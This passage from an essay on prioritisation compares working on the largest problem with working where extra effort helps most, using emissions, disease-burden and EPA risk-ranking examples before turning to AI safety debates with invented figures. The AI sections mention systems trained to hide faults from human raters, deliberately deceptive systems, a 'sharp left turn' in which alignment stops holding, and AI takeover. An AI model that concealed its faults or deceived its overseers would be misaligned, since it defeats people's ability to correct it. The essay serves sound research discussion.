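Several of Wentworth's readers made this objection. One compared gas to any method that has brought large gains but that people know cannot solve the whole problem, and argued that it would be a mistake to put all resources into such a method. Another viewed gas more favourably because it buys time. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that a tonne saved early is worth having even if the saving stops later. Both can be right, since a country could switch to gas while the switch is cheap and also pay to develop something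 that could cut emissions further. Pacala and Socolow treated flat emissions as only the first stage of their wedges plan. They wrote that emissions would eventually have to fall to zero and that research on technologies for the second half of the century should begin at once.

### Budgets and the burden of disease

In the emissions case, people judged approaches by the size of their past results. The simplest form of the reverse mistake is to judge problems by their size, and health economists spent much of the 1990s arguing about it.

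The World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) sponsored a study of how much harm each disease does. Christopher Murray of Harvard and Alan Lopez of the WHO led the work. They measured harm in *disability-adjusted life years*, each one a lost year of healthy life. A person who dies young loses many such years, and a person who lives with an illness loses a fraction of each year, depending on how severe the illness is. The total for each disease is its burden, and it was natural to conclude that the diseases with the largest burdens should get the most money.

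Alan Williams, a health economist at the University of York, attacked this use of the figures in 1999. A health service that wants to do as much good as possible needs to know what more spending on a particular treatment would achieve, not how much harm the disease does in total. Williams thought the effort of compiling those totals for the whole world would be better spent on studying treatments.

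Gavin Mooney and several colleagues had been making the same case. Mooney favoured a method called programme budgeting and marginal analysis. The managers of a health service list what each programme now spends and provides. They then ask which services they would add if a programme had a little more money, which they would drop if it had a little less, and how patients would fare in each case. If the gain from expanding one programme would exceed the loss from cutting another, they move money from the second to the first. The method compares the effects of small changes from present spending, so the managers do not need to know how large each disease is.

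Murray and Lopez answered Williams in 2000. They agreed that a health service should consider what its money would achieve, and denied that they had ever proposed to divide budgets by burden alone. The purposes of their study included providing estimates that did not come from campaigners for particular diseases, whose separate claims could add up to more deaths than had occurred. They also wanted a single unit for both problems and treatments, so that a planner could express a treatment's benefit as healthy years saved per dollar.

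The two sides were closer on how to divide a budget than the tone of the exchange suggests. Williams and Mooney were right that it should depend on what the next dollar would achieve, and Murray and Lopez did not really dispute this. They disagreed about whether the totals for each disease were worth collecting. One result suggests that they were. Depression causes few deaths directly, so it hardly appeared in mortality statistics, but Murray and Lopez ranked it fourth in the world by burden in 1990. The ranking didn't show how to treat depression or what treatment would cost, but it gave health ministers who had never considered these questions a reason to find out.

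A low burden can also mislead, because it may stay low only as long as people keep working on the disease. Polio paralysed an estimated 350,000 people in 1988, but the wild virus caused only 22 recorded cases of paralysis in 2017. A government that spent in proportion to burden would have stopped vaccinating, and the disease would have returned. Cutting spending on a problem that has almost disappeared can do a great deal of harm for each dollar saved.

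### The worst risks first

American environmental policymakers had a similar argument at about the same time. In 1987 the EPA published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its staff ranked 31 environmental problems by the risk that remained under existing controls. They deliberately left out how easy each problem was to control and what the controls would cost. The agency was spending heavily on hazardous waste sites, which its staff considered a fairly small risk, and little on radon gas in houses, which they considered a large one.

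In 1990 the EPA's scientific advisers recommended directing effort to wherever the largest reductions in risk were available. Many people concluded something slightly different, that the agency should tackle the worst risks first, and the two ideas were easily confused in the public debate. Radon shows the difference. It seeps from the ground into private homes and causes thousands of deaths from lung cancer a year, and a householder can often fix the problem quite cheaply. But the EPA can't make householders test their homes. What another million dollars of its budget would achieve therefore depends on how many people would respond to another campaign, which the ranking of risks did not measure.

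Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding collected the arguments in *Worst Things First?* (1994), which grew out of a conference held two years earlier. Supporters of ranking, several of them from the EPA, wanted to keep Congress and the newspapers from setting the agency's priorities in response to each new scare. Some opponents objected that the estimates were uncertain, or that the procedure added up risks regardless of who bore them. The sociologist Robert Bullard argued that ranking would overlook poor and black communities where several kinds of pollution occurred together.

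Other opponents wanted to start with the solutions. The biologist Barry Commoner said the great environmental successes had come from ending the use of a substance altogether, as with lead in petrol, while attempts to control pollution after it was produced had achieved little. Nicholas Ashford, a specialist in technology policy at MIT, argued that regulators should look for industries where they could prompt a change of technology. A ranking of risks takes the available remedies as given, but a strict rule can lead companies to invent better ones. In effect, Ashford was arguing that regulators can partly control the slope, as governments did with subsidies for solar power.

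The slogan "worst first" also wrongly implies that we should finish with the largest risk before starting on the next. With diminishing returns, the best plan usually works on several risks at once and doesn't finish with any of them. Finkel later proposed "solution-focused risk assessment", in which an agency would start from a list of things it could do and estimate how much each would reduce the risks, instead of studying the risks at length before considering what to do. However, the agency can only compare solutions that somebody has thought of.

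### The case for size

Nobody can estimate the gain from more work on an approach that nobody has invented, and this is the start of a serious defence of using size. Before anyone has looked for solutions, there is often no reason to expect a search to remove a larger fraction of one problem than of another. Suppose a year's search has a one in ten chance of finding a way to remove a tenth of a problem. The search is worth an expected 0.2 points of risk if the problem is 20 points, and 0.005 points if it is half a point. Size is then the best available guide to where to look. In 1996 a WHO committee on health research used disease burden in this way. It divided the burden of a disease into what existing treatments were already preventing, what they could prevent if more people received them, what they could prevent only at too high a price, and what no known treatment could prevent. Research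 might help most with the last two parts, which a ranking of existing treatments would miss.

Another defence of ranking problems by size is that size is usually easier to estimate than the gain from another unit of work. An estimate of the gain includes any error in the size, plus the error in guessing what fraction of the problem that work would remove. If the second error is large enough, someone who ranks by size alone may choose better than someone who relies on the guess.

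Suppose that problem A is ten times as large as problem B, and that an analyst thinks a year of work would remove 100 times as great a fraction of B. Taken at face value, B has ten times the slope. But if fractions that extreme are rare and the analyst's guesses are poor, the true difference is probably much smaller than 100. Let s be how widely the true fractions vary from one problem to another and e the typical error of a guess, both measured in powers of ten. If both follow a bell curve, and the analyst had no other reason to think B more tractable, the best guess at the true ratio is the estimated ratio raised to the power

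w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

If the fractions typically vary by a factor of three (s = 0.5) and guesses are typically wrong by a factor of ten (e = 1), then w is 0.2, and 100 to the power 0.2 is about 2.5. The analyst should therefore expect a year of work to remove about 2.5 times as large a fraction of B as of A, not 100 times. Because A is ten times as large as B, its slope is about four times as steep. If guesses are typically wrong by only a factor of two, w rises to about 0.73 and B's slope is about three times as steep as A's.

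So someone with very poor information about slopes is right to rely on size until they have information good enough to override it. But this argument depends on knowing the sizes. If the tenfold difference in size between A and B is a guess, the analyst has to shrink it in the same way, which may leave little difference in either comparison. The argument also assumes that the same number of people work on each problem, and that number is often easier to estimate accurately than size or slope.

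Finally, the slope may be unknown until somebody tries the work. In 1975 no calculation could have shown how cheap solar panels would become, and people found out by making them. Someone who refuses to work on a large problem until there is good evidence of progress may be waiting for evidence that only the work can produce. This justifies a trial, and a larger problem justifies a more expensive one. After the trial there is some evidence about the slope, and the size of the problem no longer justifies ignoring that evidence. A team that has worked for ten years on the largest problem in its field without progress can no longer justify the work by saying that nobody has tried.

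## How the choice has been argued in AI safety

Researchers who argue about where AI safety needs more work usually have views on both which danger is largest and what further work would achieve. They seldom put numbers on either, so it can be hard to tell which of the two they disagree about.

### Soares on the hardest part

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that most alignment researchers were not working on the problem most likely to kill us. He expects AI systems to become much more capable across many subjects quite suddenly, and whatever kept them well behaved until then to stop working. He calls this change the *sharp left turn*.

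Soares went through about a dozen research plans and asked whether each would solve this problem if it succeeded. He thought most would not. For example, a plan to train AI systems to be truthful needs a way to keep them aimed at the truth after the left turn, which is the unsolved part. Other plans try to avoid the problem, for instance by dividing work among many limited AI systems so that no single one becomes dangerous. A few address it, including Wentworth's research into whether different minds arrive at the same concepts, though Soares expected that to fail too. He presented most of the plans as imaginary conversations and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them.

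Soares was also making a claim about neglectedness, though his argument may look like the reverse mistake of choosing a problem for its size. He thought the problem was no harder than usual but that hardly anyone was trying to solve it, and he predicted "death by problem not assailed". He would have been more hopeful if two hundred people had been pursuing a hundred largely unrelated plans, even if he had doubted every plan.

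The arithmetic supports Soares if each plan has a real chance of working. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of solving the problem, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 10 per cent with five plans and 87 per cent with a hundred. If each plan's chance is only 0.02 per cent, a hundred plans have a 2 per cent chance. Soares gave no figure for a typical plan. The closest he came was a guess that research of the kind MIRI supported would take a century to succeed at its recent pace, and that fifty people might do much better than the three to six then working on it.

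Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was not convinced that the left turn was the bottleneck. He recommended working on the hardest difficulties that people can describe concretely, with examples of how they would make particular plans fail. If many plausible plans had failed for the same reason, he would have agreed that the reason deserved a name and more study. Wentworth objected that the hardest part might be describing the problem properly, in which case people who work only on the parts they can already describe will never reach it.

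Other critics questioned the size of the danger. One thought a sharp left turn unlikely and preferred to prepare for the futures he expected, and another put the chance that Soares was right at about 20 per cent. People who disagree about this probability can choose different work even if they agree about everything else. Suppose a year of work on the left turn lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points if the turn happens, and a year of work on methods for gradual progress lowers it by 0.02 points if the turn doesn't happen. Neither kind of work has any effect in the other case.

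| Chance of a sharp left turn | Expected gain from a year on the left turn | Expected gain from a year on gradual progress |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 67% | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 20% | 0.002 | 0.016 |

In this example, a better estimate of the chance of a left turn would settle the matter. Settling the real dispute would also require estimates of the two gains, which neither Soares nor his critics offered.

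One reader doubted that either kind of work was achieving much, and thought the field had made very little progress in several years despite an influx of money and talented people. The reader also suspected that the field's experts were committed to believing their own work was good and tractable. If so, additional technical alignment research of any kind could achieve little, and a person might do better working outside it.

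### Problems that trial and error cannot fix

Wentworth made a similar argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He argued that if this process works for AI alignment, we will probably survive. Most of the danger therefore lies in futures where the process fails, and people who want to reduce the danger should mostly work on those.

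Wentworth gave several ways it could fail. People may unintentionally train an AI system to hide its faults. A software company that pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages will similarly get programs that fail silently. He thought the common practice of training models on human ratings of their answers had the same effect, because it rewards any fault that the raters overlook. People may also not know what to look for. Someone could ask an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, test it thoroughly and share the design, without ever asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. And some harms take decades to appear, as those of lead in petrol did.

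The argument so far is about the size of the problem. One reader pointed out that futures where trial and error fails deserve attention only to the extent that people can make progress on them. Technology has mostly advanced by trial and error, so more work on methods that do without it may achieve little. Wentworth replied that one of the main ways to make progress is to make hidden problems visible, so that people can use trial and error on them. This was why he valued *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

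Another critic objected that trial and error could partly work. Research on human ratings might fix some faults and hide others, and a little more of it might be enough to avoid disaster. Wentworth answered that more work on it by alignment researchers would add little. Companies would train on human ratings without the researchers' help, because customers complain about faults and companies fix them. In futures where that is enough, the researchers' contribution makes no difference. The critic replied that in some futures the method works only because researchers studied it in advance, but Wentworth thought such futures too rare to matter.

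The two of them disagreed about the shape of the probability distribution for how much trial and error is required. Suppose companies will do 100 units of it in any case, and alignment researchers can add 10 more. The extra 10 units make a difference only if the amount required is between 100 and 110.

| Belief about the number of units required | Chance that 100 are too few | Fall in that chance from 10 more units |
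|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be under 50 or over 1,000 | 50% | 0 points |
| Between 10 and 1,000, with each tenfold range equally likely | 50% | 2.1 points |
| 1% chance of being under 50, otherwise over 1,000 | 99% | 0 points |

People who hold the first two beliefs agree about the size of the risk but disagree about the value of more trial and error. In the discussion, Wentworth defended something like the first belief because, he said, that argument required the fewest assumptions. His own view was closer to the third, since he thought trial and error would almost certainly fail. The critic was right to press him on the difference, because the first belief leaves an even chance that everything turns out well anyway, while the third makes finding another method urgent.

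The table doesn't show how much anyone could achieve with another method. If 10 units of work on the other method would remove 5 points of risk, even someone who holds the second belief should choose it over trial and error. If the same work would remove only a tenth of a point, that person should choose trial and error, but someone who holds the third belief should still choose the other method because nothing else would help. To settle the dispute, we would need to estimate both how likely the outcome is to be close enough for a little more trial and error to matter and how much the other method would achieve.

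In another reply, a reader questioned why sudden advances in AI mattered so much. The reader thought the real problem was that a catastrophe can't be undone, so developers have a limited number of attempts to succeed, however slowly AI improves. On that view, anything that gives them more attempts, such as slower development, also counts as progress.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) responds to Wentworth by asking whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI system that accepts correction in familiar situations, and carefully improve it until it accepts correction in all situations. The essay still calls trying to build a superintelligence this way reckless and likely to fail. These views are consistent, because each careful step could make an AI system safer while the total risk remained far too high.

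Researchers had a related argument in January 2025 about whether guarding against deliberately deceptive early systems addresses enough of the total risk to deserve a large share of research.

### Karnofsky on the middle of the curve

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, based his 2023 argument for AI safety work on the gain from extra effort. He gave humanity a better than 10 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by AI, even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He thought that things could still go many different ways, and that extra effort is most valuable when this is so. On this view, we are not stuck at the bottom of the S-shaped curve of success, where more work adds little.

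His argument does not require much optimism. On that curve, a little more work is worth about nine times as much to someone who puts the chance of success at 10 per cent as to someone who puts it at 1 per cent.

Karnofsky considered three arguments for near-certain failure. AI may advance so quickly that nobody gets to practise on systems of roughly human ability. Even systems of that ability may have dangerous ambitions. Or a few dangerous systems may be able to cause a catastrophe even if safe ones greatly outnumber them. He thought each argument was less than 50 per cent likely to be right, but one being right might be enough to make failure nearly certain. If the arguments are independent and each is just under 50 per cent likely, the chance that all three are wrong is only about one in eight. That is still above his 10 per cent, and it would be higher if the three arguments tend to be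 right or wrong together.

Karnofsky's point about slope concerns the value of effort in general. He wrote that every little bit helps, and mentioned alignment research, security, standards for AI companies, clear communication and a good reputation with regulators. This answers the people he had in mind, who believe that only a miracle or a brilliant new idea could save us. But someone who used it to justify a particular project would be committing the epsilon fallacy, because even if every item on the list helps, they would still have to find out which would help most.

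Karnofsky also suspected that some researchers say only deep new ideas matter because they would rather work on those than deal with public relations, though he admitted he didn't like making such accusations. The suspicion could equally apply to people who enjoy public relations, and it is not evidence of what either kind of work would achieve.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

People who don't know where they are on the curve can plan for several possibilities. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of future. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are enough to align AI. In the intermediate one, alignment takes a great deal more work, and in the pessimistic one, it is impossible. Anthropic gave no probability for any of them. It planned a range of research that would be useful across them and hoped that later evidence would show which was true.

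Alignment research does most of its good in the intermediate future, because there is little danger to remove in the optimistic one and the research by definition cannot succeed in the pessimistic one. Suppose the pessimistic future has a 20 per cent chance and would certainly end in catastrophe, while the intermediate future has a 40 per cent chance and would end in catastrophe 30 per cent of the time. The pessimistic future then contributes 20 percentage points to the total risk, and the intermediate one contributes 12. Alignment research that cut the intermediate future's 12 points by a twentieth would remove 0.6 points from the total, and it would not reduce the pessimistic future's 20 points at all.

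Other work could reduce the pessimistic risk, such as showing that alignment is impossible and persuading developers to stop. A programme with a 5 per cent chance of doing this if alignment is impossible would remove a full percentage point of risk. Whether to prefer it to alignment research depends on how likely each future is and how likely developers are to listen. The three-way division does not give either probability.

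The company also argued that some safety research requires very capable models, because certain problems appear only when AI is close to human ability. If so, building such models could be worth some extra danger. But anyone who estimates the gain from more of that research has to subtract the danger that comes from building the models, including any encouragement it gives to competitors.

An Anthropic researcher has since become less worried that a model trained only to predict text might develop aims of its own. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* puts the chance at 1 to 5 per cent, down from the researcher's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent, because much larger models have continued to behave like predictors. At the midpoints of these ranges, the most that work on this danger could achieve has fallen by 60 per cent. But the researcher never considered it the main danger, so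 the lower estimate does little to reduce the total risk.

Readers can easily mistake a judgement about one part of the risk for a judgement about all of it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing it, the company changed two sections to clarify that they covered failures similar to those it had found in that model, not all future risks from misalignment. Readers would need a judgement about all of those risks to tell which of the three futures we are in.

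### "Not the most valuable thing on the margin"

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, complained that when he said alignment wasn't the most valuable work "on the margin", people who worked on alignment kept thinking he was telling them to stop. Christiano, one of those people, replied that the misunderstanding was not entirely their fault.

Critch made a different claim from the one they heard, and the two can differ widely. Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 people work on alignment and 20 work on cooperation between the institutions that use AI.

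| | Alignment | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers now | 300 | 20 |
| Risk removed so far | 12 points | 2 points |
| Average per researcher | 0.04 points | 0.10 points |
| Gain from the next researcher | 0.01 points | 0.03 points |

Alignment work has done six times as much good in total as cooperation work, and stopping it would be a disaster. But the next researcher should still choose cooperation, where one more person achieves three times as much. If returns are logarithmic, the best division of the 320 people is about 267 on alignment and 53 on cooperation. So although alignment is "not the most valuable thing on the margin", eight out of nine of the people working on it should stay.

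Alignment researchers make the opposite error with the same figures when they cite the 12 points as a reason to recruit more people to alignment. Neither that total nor the average per researcher shows how much the next person would add.

Christiano's reply to Critch shows why a claim about marginal work can sound like a claim about all work. Critch had written that "marginal" researchers who think deeply should not go into making alignment cheaper, easier or better. Most people choosing a career regard themselves as marginal, so nearly everyone who reads this can take it as advice. Christiano was concerned that students at Critch's research centre might reasonably conclude that none of them should work on alignment, though he did not think Critch was telling him personally to stop. If 300 people followed advice meant for 33, the field's researchers would be divided among problems less well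 than before.

Critch had also made stronger claims in an earlier essay, which rated areas of AI research by how much they would help humanity survive. He called contributions to two areas close to alignment "not particularly helpful": making AI systems reliable in situations unlike their training, and teaching them what people prefer. If true, those claims would hold however many people were already working on the two areas. Christiano objected that Critch had left out the main way alignment research helps. If aligned systems are cheap to build, more of the systems companies use will be aligned, and misaligned ones will have less of a competitive advantage.

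Christiano considered alignment among the best ways to deal with misaligned AI, but he did not claim it was the most important thing to work on. He supported many other approaches, though he ranked some of the areas linked with Critch's view, such as the mathematics of group decisions, well below the top of his list. So the two disagreed less about the total value of alignment than the exchange suggests. They needed to estimate how much cheaper another year of research would make alignment, and how many more companies would then use aligned systems. They also needed to say how many people should move before the advice changes, because "the next thirty people should choose cooperation" is much harder to misunderstand than "alignment isn't the most valuable thing on the margin".

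### Partial progress that might do harm

In late 2025, interpretability researchers led by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed focusing on practical goals instead of trying to understand AI models completely. The proposal prompted a long online argument about whether it makes sense to reduce part of the risk while the problem as a whole remains unsolved.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, complained that large parts of the field were no longer even trying to do work that could solve misalignment. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, disagreed. He thought many current projects could prevent a catastrophe, although people might not be able to tell in advance that they would.

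Ngo then separated three kinds of work: work that mainly helps to persuade politicians and company leaders, engineering that makes models better behaved, and scientific work that might explain something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know beforehand whether a solution would work. He wanted more of the third kind. Shah replied that nearly all progress in the world comes from what Ngo was calling engineering, which includes a good deal of ordinary academic science. Another participant argued in Ngo's favour that even if no single discovery solves the problem, people who look for principles may have better ideas than people who look for the easiest way to get 80 per cent of the benefit.

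Ngo and Shah also disagreed about whether more work would help at all. Ngo was confident of the benefits of only about two areas of AI safety, interpretability and the theory of how agents reason. He was unsure whether most of the rest, including nearly all work on governance, was helpful, harmful or neutral on average. Shah accepted that any part of the field had at least a 10 per cent chance of making things worse, but thought that the field as a whole reduced the risk substantially on average.

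A project that might do harm can still reduce risk on average. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of removing 0.05 points of risk, a 30 per cent chance of doing nothing and a 10 per cent chance of adding 0.05 points. On average it removes 0.025 points. If the chances of helping and harming were equal, the average would be zero. Shah was claiming something like the first case, while Ngo's doubts are consistent with either.

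Ngo said he would go further than Shah and claim that whole groups of projects, not only single ones, fail to reliably improve matters. That depends on whether the projects go wrong for the same reason. A hundred independent projects like the one above would remove about 2.5 points between them, with practically no chance of doing harm overall. But if they all depend on one assumption, there is still a 10 per cent chance that together they add 5 points, for example by making dangerous models look safe enough to release. Evidence of a shared cause like this would make Ngo's position much stronger, while Shah's would benefit from evidence that the harms are unrelated.

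Shah was surprised that Ngo thought a catastrophe less than 50 per cent likely. If the outcome is that uncertain, Shah argued, we are probably near the middle of the S-shaped curve, where many modest improvements should help. He allowed for exceptions, and one of them shows that Ngo's views can be consistent. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that success is 99 per cent likely, and a 30 per cent chance that it is only 1 per cent likely. The overall chance of success is 70 per cent, but the slope is about a twentieth of what it would be at the 70 per cent point on the curve, because we are near one end of the curve in both cases. The first row in the table for Wentworth's dispute shows the same pattern. Shah thought few people really held such a view, and Ngo did not adopt it in the exchange.

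By the end of the exchange, Ngo and Shah had each noticed an exaggeration. Ngo had described people doing partial work as having "given up", and Shah had described Ngo as believing that everyone will die unless we understand intelligence deeply. Ngo blamed this on writing quickly and in some frustration. Critch had complained about the same confusion. The claim that some work won't solve the whole problem was exaggerated into the claim that it is useless, and the claim that we need more fundamental research into the claim that nothing else can help.

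Partial progress is a reasonable aim if it lowers the risk by more than anything else the same people could do. A researcher who could either remove 0.25 percentage points of risk by engineering or have a 1 per cent chance of removing 40 points through a scientific discovery should try for the discovery, because the attempt removes 0.4 points on average. If the chance of the discovery is 0.1 per cent, the engineering is better. The participants strongly preferred some kinds of work but did not compare projects in this way.

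### Which future to prepare for

Forecasters can also divide possible futures by how much governments and companies are willing to do about the danger. Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, did this in 2025 when he discussed the risk of misalignment under four plans, labelled A to D. A later roadmap, presented as a very rough draft, advises a responsible frontier AI company in a scenario it calls Plan C. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, much of the advice is about what the company should change if events differ from the most likely course.

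Advice for one scenario is useful, but to decide which scenario deserves the most work, we need to know how likely each one is, how dangerous it would be and how much it would help to do more work on it. The figures below for three scenarios are invented. Each gain is for 100 researcher-years of technical work suited to that scenario.

| Scenario | Chance that it happens | Risk if it happens | Contribution to total risk | Gain if it happens | Expected gain |
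|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments agree to slow down | 10% | 10% | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| The leading company is careful | 30% | 25% | 7.5 points | 4 points | 1.2 points |
| The leading company is careless | 60% | 50% | 30 points | 1 point | 0.6 points |

The scenario with a careless company is the most likely one and accounts for 78 per cent of the total risk. Technical work is still worth twice as much if it is designed for a careful company, because a careful company would use more of the results.

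The table leaves out work that makes one scenario more likely than another. The danger is 50 per cent with the careless company and 25 per cent with the careful one, so each percentage point of probability shifted from the first to the second removes a quarter of a point of risk. If 100 researcher-years of persuasion could shift five percentage points, they would remove 1.25 points of risk, slightly more than the best technical work, but only 0.5 if they could shift just two.

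The two kinds of work also help each other. After the technical programme has lowered the risk with a careful company from 25 to 21 per cent, each percentage point that persuasion adds to the probability of a careful company reduces the overall risk by 0.29 points instead of 0.25. Better methods, in turn, reduce the risk more when companies are more likely to use them. An estimate of either slope that ignores the other work will therefore be too low if that work is going well.
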